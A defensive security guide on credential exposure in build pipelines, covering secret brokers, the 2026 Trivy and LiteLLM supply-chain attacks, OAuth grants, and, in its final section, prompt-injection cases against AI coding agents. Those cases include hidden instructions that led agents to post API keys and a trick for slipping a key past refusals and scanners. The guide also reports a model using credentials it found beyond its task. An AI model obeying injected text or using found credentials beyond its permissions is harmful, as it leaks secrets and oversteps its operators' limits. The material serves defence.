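Splitting the job accounts for much of the improvement. If the lab had installed the three brokers but kept one job, the library could have had its own program signed, uploaded it and listed it as the latest update, even with every broker working as designed. The attacker would have had no lasting credential afterwards, but customers would have been installing the malware.

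Setting up three brokers for three secrets is a lot of work. A small team could reasonably start with a broker for the signing key and replace the registry password by switching to a registry that accepts workload identity. Grafana stopped pushing container images directly to Docker Hub on 27 May and moved to Google Cloud's registry, which accepts a job's OIDC token. Grafana didn't give its reasons.

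### Is the broker the richest target?

A broker that can issue credentials for every system in the company is a tempting target, and brokers have had serious flaws. In 2025, the identity security company Cyata found 14 in HashiCorp Vault and a competitor, CyberArk's Conjur. The most severe let an attacker take over the vault under certain conditions without a valid login, according to The Hacker News (2025). The makers fixed the flaws before Cyata published its findings. Cyata describes all 14 as high severity, but on its own list, eight have severity scores below 7 out of 10, the usual threshold for "high".

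More flaws followed in 2026 in OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault. TechTarget's *Nvidia adopts OpenBao, open source fork of HashiCorp's Vault* reports that Nvidia uses it to supply secrets to programs on its cloud service. MLabs' *OpenBao 2.7.2 security fixes* lists four flaws that the project fixed on 26 October, three of them rated high and three inherited from Vault. One let a user who was allowed to import a cryptographic key under one name import it under any name. Another meant that some rules denying access didn't work. Token brokers have had flaws too. Anyone could make early versions of Octo STS send requests inside their owner's network by sending them a malicious token, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-52477 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

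The objection is right about how bad a takeover of the broker would be, but weaker on how likely one is compared with the alternative. Without a broker, the same secrets are already together in GitHub's store, and GitHub copies them to runners that download and execute hundreds of strangers' packages every day. A broker runs one program, which a small team can patch and keep off the public internet. The attacks on TanStack, LiteLLM and Grafana all began with code or keys outside a broker of this kind, but that isn't a fair test because fewer companies use brokers. There seem to be no public figures comparing the two.

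A lab can also limit what an attacker gains by taking over a broker. HashiCorp advises giving each database its own administrator account in Vault, with only the permissions needed to create less privileged accounts. The lab can also run separate brokers for tests and releases. Access to model weights should probably not go through a general broker, since cloud storage accepts workload identity directly.

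The Octo STS App needs many permissions to cover its users' varied needs, and Chainguard reviews them every quarter. A lab that uses Chainguard's free hosted version lets an outside company issue tokens for its code, but it can run its own copy instead.

### Who can ask, and who holds the broker's own keys

If a job needs a stored password to log in to the broker, the team still has to protect one secret that gives access to all the others. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem, and OIDC tokens solve it for jobs on GitHub. Kalfus, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, notes that a team can tie individual workflows in a repository to different Vault roles, so that the nightly tests and the release get different secrets. Vault's trust policy needs the same care as one on AWS. According to HashiCorp's *Retrieve Vault secrets from GitHub Actions*, one login configuration can serve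 many pipelines, so a careless wildcard there could expose all of them.

The broker's own credentials don't expire automatically. Anyone who has the password to Vault's administrator account in a database can create any account there that Vault can. HashiCorp strongly recommends having Vault change that password right after setup, so that no person knows it, and never using the account for anything else. Vault can't rotate its own key for MongoDB Atlas, a hosted database, so the lab has to replace that key by hand.

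Vault starts with a root token that can do anything, which the administrators should revoke once they have set up ordinary accounts. They can create another later if enough holders of Vault's recovery keys cooperate. The token broker's equivalent is the App's private key. github-token-broker's developer warns that an attacker who can read the key from the cloud account "has already won", whatever the broker's rules, so people with administrator rights in that account need the same scrutiny as the broker's administrators. LiteLLM's October breach began with a similar master key for an AI gateway, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

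### Outages, emergency access and logs

When a broker fails, new jobs can't get credentials and releases stop. Running jobs can continue with the accounts they have, but Vault can't delete accounts while it is down, which is another reason to set expiry dates in the database too. A backup Vault helps only if it can reach the databases. HashiCorp warns that if a whole region fails and both Vault and a database switch to their backups, Vault may still try to connect to the original database, and recommends a separate configuration for the backup.

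Upgrades can cause outages too. MLabs, a consultancy, migrated a test copy of Vault to OpenBao 2.7.1 and found that two staff login methods still appeared in the list but no longer worked, because OpenBao had moved them into separate plug-ins.

Logging problems can also bring the broker down. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault does not answer requests if none of its enabled logs can record them, since an attacker could otherwise act unseen. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* describes how a network fault can leave Vault waiting for a remote log and stop it responding. A second log on a local disk helps when the remote one fails outright, but may not when the remote one hangs. An outage could delay a lab's urgent release, but issuing signing approvals without a record would be worse.

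Emergency access therefore has to work without the broker. For a database, the lab can keep a separate administrator login offline, require two people to retrieve it, and replace it after each use. For signing, the lab can keep a second hardware module that holds the same key. The lab should also check for circular dependencies. If the pipeline that repairs the broker gets its credentials from the broker, nobody can use that pipeline during an outage. These arrangements tend to become outdated, so the team needs to rehearse them, perhaps twice a year.

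A signing service or proxy handles every use of the secret, so its log can be complete. A vault or token broker can log only that it issued a credential, so investigators need the database's or GitHub's own log to learn what the holder did next. Logs can also have faults, such as one OpenBao (2026) fixed in May 2026 that left out certain request details when the caller logged in and made the request in a single step. The log should go to a system that the broker's administrators can't alter, because whoever takes over the broker will probably try to erase the evidence.

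## Limit the credentials that third-party tools hold

A broker controls what a lab's own jobs receive, but outside tools often get access without going through it. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy, a popular open-source vulnerability scanner maintained by the security company Aqua Security, and stole credentials from the build jobs that ran it. Five days later they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway.

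### Where an outside tool's access comes from

A lab can usefully sort outside tools by how they hold access, because that determines how a thief would reach the credential and how the lab can cut the tool off.

| How the tool holds access | Examples | What a thief gains by breaking into the supplier | How the lab ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its code runs in the lab's job | Scanners, actions, libraries | Every secret the job can read | Take the tool out of the job and replace those secrets |
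| It stores the lab's keys | AI gateways, hosted build services | The stored keys | Revoke each key at the service that issued it |
| An employee gave it an OAuth grant | AI assistants, note-taking and calendar apps | Whatever the grant allows on that account | Withdraw the grant |

Code that runs in a job can read the job's secrets without anybody granting it access, so the risk is easy to underestimate. A service that stores keys can leak them without any hostile code reaching the lab, and the only trace may be in the logs of the systems those keys open. OAuth grants are the hardest to find because the outside company keeps the token, where a scan of the lab's code and pipelines won't reach it.

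Some tools hold access in more than one way. LiteLLM can run as a library inside a job or as a server that stores a company's keys for AI providers, and both uses caused problems in 2026.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The chain began with a workflow that ran under `pull_request_target`, the kind that later let an attacker into TanStack. Sources give different dates, probably because they describe two events. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) dates the theft of Trivy's credentials to 27 February, while StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) dates a takeover of the repository to 28 February. Boost Security's *20 Days Later* (2026) links the theft on the 27th to one GitHub account, and CloudSEK reports Aqua's finding that another account, active on the 28th, behaved like an automated testing bot.

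Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials over a few days, without revoking all the old ones at the same time. According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets, though this is unconfirmed. CloudSEK's chronology offers a simpler explanation, in which a second user's token stayed live after 1 March and appeared again in the attack on 19 March. Either way, the attackers could still publish under Trivy's name nearly three weeks after the clean-up.

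At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers began moving the version tags of two GitHub Actions, one that runs Trivy and one that installs it, to malicious commits. They also used the project's release workflow to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the altered script that both actions ran. The first half stole credentials, including secrets in the runner's memory, and the second half was the normal scanning code, so users got the scan results they expected.

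The attackers moved 76 of the scanning action's 77 tags and all seven of the installer's, according to both Aqua's timeline and the advisory. The figure of 75 that also circulates seems to come from early outside research, though Aqua repeats it in one passage. According to the advisory, GitHub's immutable releases protected the remaining tag, 0.35.0. The project had enabled this feature, which prevents changes to published releases, on 4 March. However, Aqua also notes that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers used as their starting point.

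Teams that had pinned the scanning action to an exact commit were safe, unless the commit was from before 9 April 2025. Those older commits didn't pin the installer, so teams using them could still run the malicious installer. Teams that pin an action also need to check what it downloads.

Aqua thought it had contained the attack that evening, but on 22 March the attackers used stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a public library of container images, to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua says its commercial products were unaffected because it builds them on separate systems and adopts the open-source code only after a delay.

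To check its logs, a team needs to know when each malicious component was available. The first four rows come from the advisory, and the last comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

| Malicious component | Available (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to about 21:42 |
| Scanning action, 76 tags | 19 March, about 17:43, to 20 March, about 05:40 |
| Installer action, 7 tags | 19 March, about 17:43 to 21:44 |
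| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, about 01:40 |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39, for about 40 minutes |

### How the theft reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, for a security-testing job. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the job could access over 230 secrets, including tokens for publishing the package, database addresses and keys for dozens of AI providers. A vulnerability scan needs almost none of these. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, attributed the compromise to static release credentials, to running all the pipeline's steps in one shared environment, and to installing whatever version of Trivy was newest.

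They described this as their "present understanding", and the evidence for the last step is weaker than most accounts suggest. Boost Security sampled the job's logs from 19 to 24 March, and every run it checked had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM's workflows didn't use the altered GitHub Actions either. Boost Security thinks the most likely route is a developer's machine or another job that fetched the malicious program directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases to an API token that leaked through Trivy, so the link to Trivy is well supported. But CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the job, the token or the login record that would show exactly how the token leaked.

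The upload was also disputed. CloudSEK first wrote that LiteLLM's own build had published the malicious versions, while LiteLLM said the attackers had bypassed its pipeline and uploaded them straight to PyPI. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts cover two stages of the same attack, first the theft of the credential and then its use. A direct upload better explains how the versions reached PyPI, since Boost Security found no matching releases on GitHub.

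The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials only if a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM.

Many of the people affected had never chosen to use LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes how a researcher at FutureSearch received it because a plug-in for the AI code editor Cursor depended on it. A bug in the malware launched so many processes that the machine crashed, and the researcher traced the crash to the package. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

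Trend Micro says PyPI quarantined the releases after about three hours, while LiteLLM says it took 40 minutes. LiteLLM took part in the removal, so its figure is probably more accurate. But LiteLLM also advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, so searches should cover that wider window. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pins its dependencies to specific versions.

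The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. At 12:49 UTC they used it to close the public warning about the malware. Nine minutes later they started making the company's private repositories public, exposing 70 in just over three minutes. Some held customers' production set-ups.

### What the stolen archive can and cannot prove

In August 2026 security companies began publishing analyses of files they believe the attackers collected. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), from the security company Hudson Rock, describes an archive of 153 gigabytes and 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 build-runner records to 2,488 corporate domains. If each record is one file, nearly three-quarters of the files have no identified owner, and the companies that own them can't find them by searching for their own domains.

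Most of the 2,188 organisations examined in SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lost data through the Trivy scanner, not through the LiteLLM releases, which Hudson Rock and many headlines blamed for the whole archive. SOCRadar found that the attackers had started collecting from 2,085 of them (95%) before the malicious LiteLLM went live on 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, about 20 minutes after the attackers began moving Trivy's tags. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* now carries an update to the same effect. A company that searched only for LiteLLM could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that its secrets were safe.

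The records contain many credentials besides AI keys. SOCRadar counted AWS access keys from 321 organisations, private keys from 481 and OpenAI keys from 157. GitHub Actions and GitLab appear almost equally often, so the problem wasn't specific to one build system.

The number of secrets listed for a company is a poor guide to the damage. One organisation has 3,459 secrets from only six files, which may be very long lists of variables. Volkswagen has none, despite 2,242 recorded pipeline runs. The company names also need checking, because Hudson Rock found that a run with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM had taken place on the servers of its subsidiary AdsWizz.

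If an organisation appears in the archive, the attackers probably hold a file from its systems. That does not mean that the keys in the file worked or that anyone used them. CloudSEK, whose own list covers more than 2,500 organisations, says its figures are not proof that each one was successfully attacked. The company would not tell The Hacker News whether it had warned the organisations before publishing, or whether any had disputed their inclusion.

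Proven misuse of credentials is rarer. Checkmarx, which makes security tools, said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the theft of about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission AWS account. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it.

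The few public cases among nearly 2,500 domains may mean that the attackers used very little of what they took, that they haven't had time to try all the keys, or that some victims didn't notice or publish a theft. In July the FBI warned that the group was likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. SOCRadar has since seen a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data. For a company on the list, the sensible response is to replace every long-lived secret its affected runners could reach, without waiting for evidence of misuse.

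### Why an AI gateway concentrates risk

An AI gateway lets a company with 30 applications keep its OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys on one server and give each application a limited key for the gateway. As with a secret broker, malicious code in one application can't steal the provider keys, and staff can cut off that application alone. But the server then holds paid access to every provider, and every prompt and reply passes through it.

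Keys can leak from such a server without an attacker. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) described a fault involving guardrails, which are checks that a company adds to inspect requests. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM could log that result along with the authorization header, which carries the caller's key. The keys then appeared in plain text in the spending logs, where administrators could read them, and could also appear in records sent to a company's monitoring system, where everyone with access could read them. LiteLLM lists the duration of the fault as unknown.

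The fault spread keys to people and systems that didn't need them. A lab that sends its gateway's records to an outside monitoring company could have unknowingly given that company working keys. Full request logging is often the quickest way to diagnose a problem, so it's worth sending a dummy key through the gateway and searching every log for it.

A more dangerous flaw followed in April. The code that checks whether a caller's key is valid was open to SQL injection, which lets text from a caller run as part of a database command. In a gateway, that database can also hold the keys. Any caller can reach the key check because it runs before the gateway trusts them. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media (2026), which quotes advice to assess such a component like a secrets manager rather than an ordinary open-source package.

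The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the last clean version before the March attack (1.82.6) and the clean release that followed it (1.83.0). A company that followed LiteLLM's security advice in March and then stopped updating was therefore running a vulnerable gateway in April. Waiting a week before installing a new release protects against malicious versions, but here it would have left the gateway vulnerable for several days after attacks began. A lab needs somebody who reads the security notices for its gateway and can approve an urgent fix the same day.

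LiteLLM has since announced that it will send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations privately before publishing them, because attackers can use AI to turn a public fix into a working attack. This helps the organisations that receive the fixes early, but everyone else has to wait. Recipients also have to trust the private channel as another supplier, which matters because LiteLLM's own pipeline published malware again in October.

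A lab can keep the benefits of a gateway while limiting the damage from a breach. It can run separate gateways for experiments and products, keep both off the public internet, and set a spending limit on each key at the provider, where someone who takes over the gateway can't raise it. The server should hold only what the gateway needs. The March malware searched the same machine for cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords, none of which had anything to do with AI models.

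### How an OAuth grant exposed Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, disclosed a breach that began with an outside AI tool called Context.ai. By Vercel's account, attackers broke into Context.ai, used that access to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, and from there entered some of Vercel's internal systems. They could read environment variables belonging to some customers.

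Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer. A Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool broad permissions. Vercel's purchasing department would have had no contract to review, and a scan of its repositories would have found no key.

An OAuth grant gives an application a token after the employee logs in, so the application doesn't need the employee's password or second login factor. Many grants include a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens for months without asking the employee again. Changing the employee's password may not cancel the refresh token. A thief who copies it from the application's servers may also be able to get new access tokens, and the thief's requests can look like the approved application's ordinary activity.

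Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading its value afterwards, and Vercel said it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained any of those values. The damage therefore depended on a setting that customers had to choose for each variable. A lab that hosts a website or demonstration on an outside platform should mark every secret this way. Better still, it should keep the keys for its models and training data off the platform.

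The employee's grant was a problem for Vercel because the account could be used to reach internal systems. The same tool with the same permissions would have exposed much less if it had been connected to an account that could access only a calendar. Reviews should therefore start with the grants made by administrators, release engineers and others whose accounts can reach production systems.

### The chance that at least one tool fails

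The number of outside tools a lab uses matters less than the number that can reach something valuable. As a rough calculation, suppose a lab uses 40 tools, and attackers have a 2% chance of compromising each one in a given year. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody publishes a reliable rate. If compromises are independent, the chance that at least one tool is compromised that year is 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴⁰, or about 55%.

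Suppose only five of the 40 tools can reach a valuable secret. The chance that at least one of those five fails is 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵, or about 10%. The lab is just as likely as before to use a compromised tool, but much less likely to lose a valuable secret through one. The table gives the same calculation for other assumed rates.

| Assumed yearly chance per tool | At least one of 40 tools | At least one of 5 tools |
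|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 23% |

A wrong guess about the rate changes the comparison fairly little, but a wrong count of the tools that can reach a secret changes it more. LiteLLM's team could reasonably have counted Trivy among the harmless tools, because a scanner doesn't need a publishing token. But the job that ran Trivy could reach that token and over 230 other secrets, so every outside program in that job should have been counted as able to reach a secret.

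The weakest assumption is that tools fail independently. Outside tools depend on one another, and attackers use credentials stolen through one to alter the next. One group moved Trivy's tags on 19 March, took over a Checkmarx scanning action on 23 March, and published a malicious version of LiteLLM on 24 March, compromising three tools in six days. If 40 tools failed independently at 2% a year, the chance of three or more failing in a whole year would be under 5%.

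If failures are linked, 55% can overestimate the chance of at least one compromise in a year. The expected number of compromised tools is still 0.8 a year (40 × 0.02), but clustered failures mean more years with none and some years with many. In the extreme case where all 40 tools fail together, the chance of any failure is only 2%, but the lab would lose everything its tools hold. A lab should therefore plan for several suppliers being compromised in the same week. Its staff would have to replace many credentials at the same time, and they couldn't assume that one security tool would catch the failure of another.

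### Reviewing each tool

The review's five steps are to remove, narrow, isolate, expire and monitor. The order matters because removing a tool leaves nothing to maintain, whereas monitoring usually detects a theft only after it has happened.

| Step | Scanner in a build job | AI gateway | App with an OAuth grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Drop scanners that duplicate each other | Shut down old test gateways | Withdraw grants that nobody uses |
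| Narrow | Let it read only the files it scans | Limit which models and how much spending each key allows | Allow one folder or repository instead of the whole account |
| Isolate | Run it in a job without release secrets | Give it its own server and database | Connect it to an account without administrator rights |
| Expire | Use a token that ends with the job | Use workload identity where the provider accepts it | Require renewed approval every few months |
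| Monitor | Log the addresses it contacts | Alert on unusual spending and new administrators | Alert on new grants and large downloads |

A lab that drops its vulnerability scanner will miss flaws the scanner would have found. Writing a replacement in-house exposes the lab to its own mistakes instead of a supplier's. The best tools to remove are those the lab doesn't need, such as one whose trial has ended, a second scanner that reports the same problems, or an assistant whose only user has left.

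Running a scanner on a machine with no secrets usually achieves more than adjusting the scanner's own permissions, because it works even when the scanner has to read the whole machine. Trend Micro argues that scanners need broad access by design, including to environment variables and the runner's memory. That is true of some, such as tools that hunt for leaked secrets, but a scanner that checks a list of packages against known vulnerabilities needs only the list.

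LiteLLM took this approach after the March attack. It planned to split its pipeline into four separate environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. With that split, a malicious scanner could have read the scanning job's files but not the PyPI token. The first release from the new pipeline came out within a week of the attack, so the change can be quick. Moving 230 secrets into the right environments probably takes longer, and Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* described the isolation as something LiteLLM had "begun moving to".

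A build job's short-lived token expires automatically, but a key in a hosted service often has no end date unless the customer sets one. The lab can set an expiry date at the provider, where possible, or record one in its list of secrets and replace the key by hand. It can approximate expiry for OAuth grants by withdrawing them on a schedule and letting employees approve them again. Employees who no longer need the app usually won't.

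To review OAuth grants, an administrator exports the list of connected applications from each system that issues grants, such as Google Workspace, GitHub and Slack. The list should show who approved each application, what permissions it has and when it was last used. The permissions need careful reading, because an approval screen may use nearly the same words for access to files the app created and access to every file in the account. Google Workspace and GitHub also let administrators require approval before staff can connect new applications. Employees will find that slow, so the lab should approve low-risk permissions automatically and answer other requests within about a day. Otherwise staff may connect the tool to a personal account and copy work files into it.

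Good monitoring compares a tool's activity with what it should be doing. The malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on PyPI without a matching release on GitHub, so a check that compares the two after each upload could have raised an alarm within minutes. A scanner contacting a new address is another warning sign. The altered Trivy sent its data to an address that differed from Aqua's own by two swapped letters. A person reading a log could easily miss the difference, but a list of permitted addresses would have blocked the connection.

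## Limit the credentials that AI coding agents hold

Attackers altered Trivy's code to make it steal secrets, but an AI coding agent can leak them with its code unchanged, because the text it reads affects what it does. A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads a project, edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task. Engineers run agents on their laptops, and companies also put them in build pipelines to review changes, sort bug reports or write fixes.

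### How an agent differs from a script

Suppose the lab with the command-line coding tool wants to label new bug reports automatically. A script could look for certain words in each report and use the job token to add a label. Anyone who reads the script can see that it never touches the job's other secrets. An agent would instead get a goal and some tools, such as a file reader and a shell to run commands, and the model would decide which to use. The workflow file shows only what the agent could do, so the team has to assume that the agent may use any secret it can reach.

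The model also receives the lab's instructions and the stranger's bug report together as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. If the report contains an instruction, the model may follow it, which researchers call prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) saw attempts at this in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the agent receives in the issue's raw text but GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer looking at the page would have seen an ordinary report.

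Even the labelling agent needs an API key for its own model, which the script doesn't. An agent on a laptop usually has access to much more, because it runs under the developer's account. If the developer has logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, the agent can use that login on every repository the developer can open, including those unrelated to the task.

Agents sometimes use credentials they find even when no outsider has prompted them to. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found during its task to reach the real internet and later used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's live database. The model had been instructed to hack a fictional target in a simulation, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

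### Hidden instructions that exposed tokens

In 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan tested Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. The agent could run shell commands and post comments, and its job had access to an Anthropic API key and the job token. The action copied the pull request's title into the agent's prompt. Techzine reports that when Guan opened a pull request with instructions in the title, the agent posted both secrets in a comment as "findings".

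Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. According to Guan's account, republished by ThreatCluster, Anthropic responded by blocking the command that lists running programs and adding security advice to the documentation. Blocking one command does little when a shell offers many other ways to read the same data. The documentation now says the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. ThreatCluster also quotes its advice to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. That setting covers pull requests from forks, so an agent that starts when somebody opens an issue would still run immediately.

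Guan then tried the method on other companies' agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. Google's Gemini CLI Action puts the text of GitHub issues into its agent's prompt. The researchers added text that imitated a section of trusted instructions, and the agent posted its Gemini API key in a public comment. The security company Aikido reports that workflows using OpenAI's Codex action or GitHub's AI Inference have the same weakness if they insert strangers' text directly into the prompt.

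Microsoft found a subtler gap in Anthropic's more general Claude Code action. To guard against hostile text, Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox without the secrets. But the agent's file reader ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, which still had them. In a laboratory test, hidden text led the agent to open a system file that lists the program's environment variables, including the Anthropic API key. The text was worded as a routine review and included an instruction to give the key in an altered form, which got the key past both the model's refusal to reveal keys and GitHub's secret scanner.

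Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and by 5 May Anthropic had released a version that stops the file reader from opening such files. The agent still ran in a job with the key, so the fix works only if Anthropic found every file that could expose it.

An attacker seems to have used this kind of weakness in February 2026. Adnan Khan, the researcher who had demonstrated cache poisoning in 2024, described a flaw in the pipeline of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline used Claude to sort new issues and let it run commands no matter who had opened the issue. An issue's title could therefore lead the agent to run a stranger's code, which could poison a cache that Cline's release job later loaded. Cline removed the workflow soon after Khan published. About a week later, somebody used a Cline upload token to publish a version of Cline that installed a different AI agent on users' machines.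 Cline had tried to revoke its exposed tokens but had deleted the wrong one.

Better instructions to the model help a little. Microsoft suggests telling the agent that everything in an issue, comment or file is data from an untrusted author, and giving it one narrow task. It recommends this as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. It shouldn't be the only layer, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a hidden instruction works on one attempt in a hundred and attempts are independent, an attacker who opens 200 issues has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The true chance could be higher, since a real attacker can learn from each failure.

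### Login files and logs

Malware can also use an agent directly. In August 2025 attackers published eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, which stayed on npm for five hours and 20 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that the malware instructed victims' own AI tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search the machine for tokens, SSH keys and other sensitive files. The malware then uploaded the results to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. Within days, attackers used stolen logins for GitHub's command-line tool to make companies' private repositories public.

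The malware in the October 2026 LiteLLM release looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, along with cloud keys and browser logins, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A coding agent saves a login file so that the user doesn't have to sign in every time. Anyone who copies the file can usually run the models at the user's expense, and if it contains a refresh token, the access can outlast the day's session. Teams therefore need to add these files to their list of secrets and sign out of agents they no longer use. After a theft, a team could easily replace its cloud keys but forget to sign its agents out.

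Credentials can also leak from an agent into a log. On 21 October LiteLLM said it had seen Claude Code put the user's GitHub token into a response body, the main part of a reply. If a company sends the agent's traffic through an AI gateway that records response bodies, the token ends up in the gateway's log, much as callers' keys did in LiteLLM's guardrail fault.

LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had taken its engineers' GitHub tokens from such logs. Two days later it published a full investigation, and it now warns that parts of the earlier account were inaccurate or incomplete. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the investigation, the attacker instead took the first token from LiteLLM's agent platform, which used the organisation owner's login to file pull requests, and then ran workflows that stole the other two. LiteLLM didn't say in its correction notice whether the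 observation about Claude Code was among the errors. That observation still rests on one company's report, but gateway users can check it by searching their logs for the fixed prefixes of GitHub's tokens.

### Keep credentials outside the sandbox

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent's workflow at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The table shows how the rule applies to three workflows at the example lab.

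| Workflow | Reads strangers' text | Reaches secrets or private data | Changes things or connects out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label public bug reports | Yes | No, if the model key is out of reach | Yes, but only labels |
| Fix a bug in private code for an engineer | Ideally not | Yes | Yes, on one branch |
| Summarise outside contributions using private design notes | Yes | Yes | No, staff read the summary inside the company |

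The second workflow is the hardest to keep within the rule because an agent that fixes bugs reads the documentation of outside packages, error messages and sometimes web pages, all of which can contain instructions from strangers. The first workflow complies only if the agent can call its model without being able to read the key, for example through a proxy that adds the key outside the agent's environment.

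In October 2025, Anthropic described how the web version of Claude Code applies the same idea to users' credentials. Each session runs in its own sandbox, and the user's Git credentials and signing keys stay outside it. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI lets a setup script use the customer's secrets to install what the project needs, then removes the secrets before the agent starts.

Both designs have gaps. A sandbox protects only against the tools that run inside it, as Microsoft's test of the file reader showed. A team can check its set-up by planting a dummy secret outside the sandbox and asking the agent to read it with each of its tools. With OpenAI's design, the setup script downloads packages while the secrets are present, so a malicious package like the March version of Axios could take them before the agent starts. The script may also leave a login file behind. If the agent needs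 a database password to run the tests, someone will be tempted to save it in a file.

Anthropic put a proxy between the agent's sandbox and GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks each Git request, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch assigned to its session, before adding the real token.

A hijacked agent behind such a proxy can still read the whole repository and push anything to its own branch. If the lab has a test workflow that runs on every branch and uses stored secrets, the push triggers a job that runs the agent's code with access to those secrets. A trust policy that accepts every branch gives that code access to the cloud in the same way. Before adopting a repository proxy, a lab should therefore check what its pipeline does when someone pushes a new branch.

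### Give each agent its own identity

An agent with its own account can have less access than the developer who uses it, and investigators can tell the agent's actions from the developer's. GitHub's Copilot coding agent commits under its own name and works in one repository at a time. On a laptop, a developer can approximate this by giving the agent a token that covers one repository and expires within days, and running it in a container or under a separate user account that can't read the developer's login files. Developers who move between many repositories will find the extra tokens tedious and may go back to using their own login.

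Okta, which sells login systems, assigns every agent a human owner who is responsible for removing its access. It also offers short-lived tokens that, like SPIRE's certificates, work only for a program that holds the matching private key. These tokens would have helped against leaks through comments or logs, but they don't stop a hijacked agent, because its program holds the key and the service accepts its requests.

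An employee may also be able to use a shared agent to fetch records that they can't open directly, for example if a company's finance agent serves several departments with one powerful credential. LiteLLM describes a design in which its gateway identifies who started each request and ties the agent's access, credentials and spending to that person. This protection depends on the gateway's check on who is calling. LiteLLM fixed a flaw in version 1.84.0 that, under three specific conditions, let callers use protected management functions without logging in.

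### Start with read-only access, and approve what leaves

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which Microsoft points to as a model for pipelines, gives the agent's job read-only access by default. To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent writes a request, and a separate job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. A hijacked agent therefore never holds a token that can change the repository.

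An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets by putting what it has read into an approved comment. The second job can scan the text for secrets, but in Microsoft's test an altered key got past GitHub's scanner. Restricting what the agent can output is safer than improving the scanning. An agent that can only choose one of eight labels reveals at most three bits per issue, so an attacker would need about 200 issues to extract a key of 100 random characters, which contains roughly 600 bits. One free-text comment could hold the whole key. The agent's job also shouldn't share a cache with release jobs, since TanStack's attacker poisoned a cache from a job with read-only permissions.

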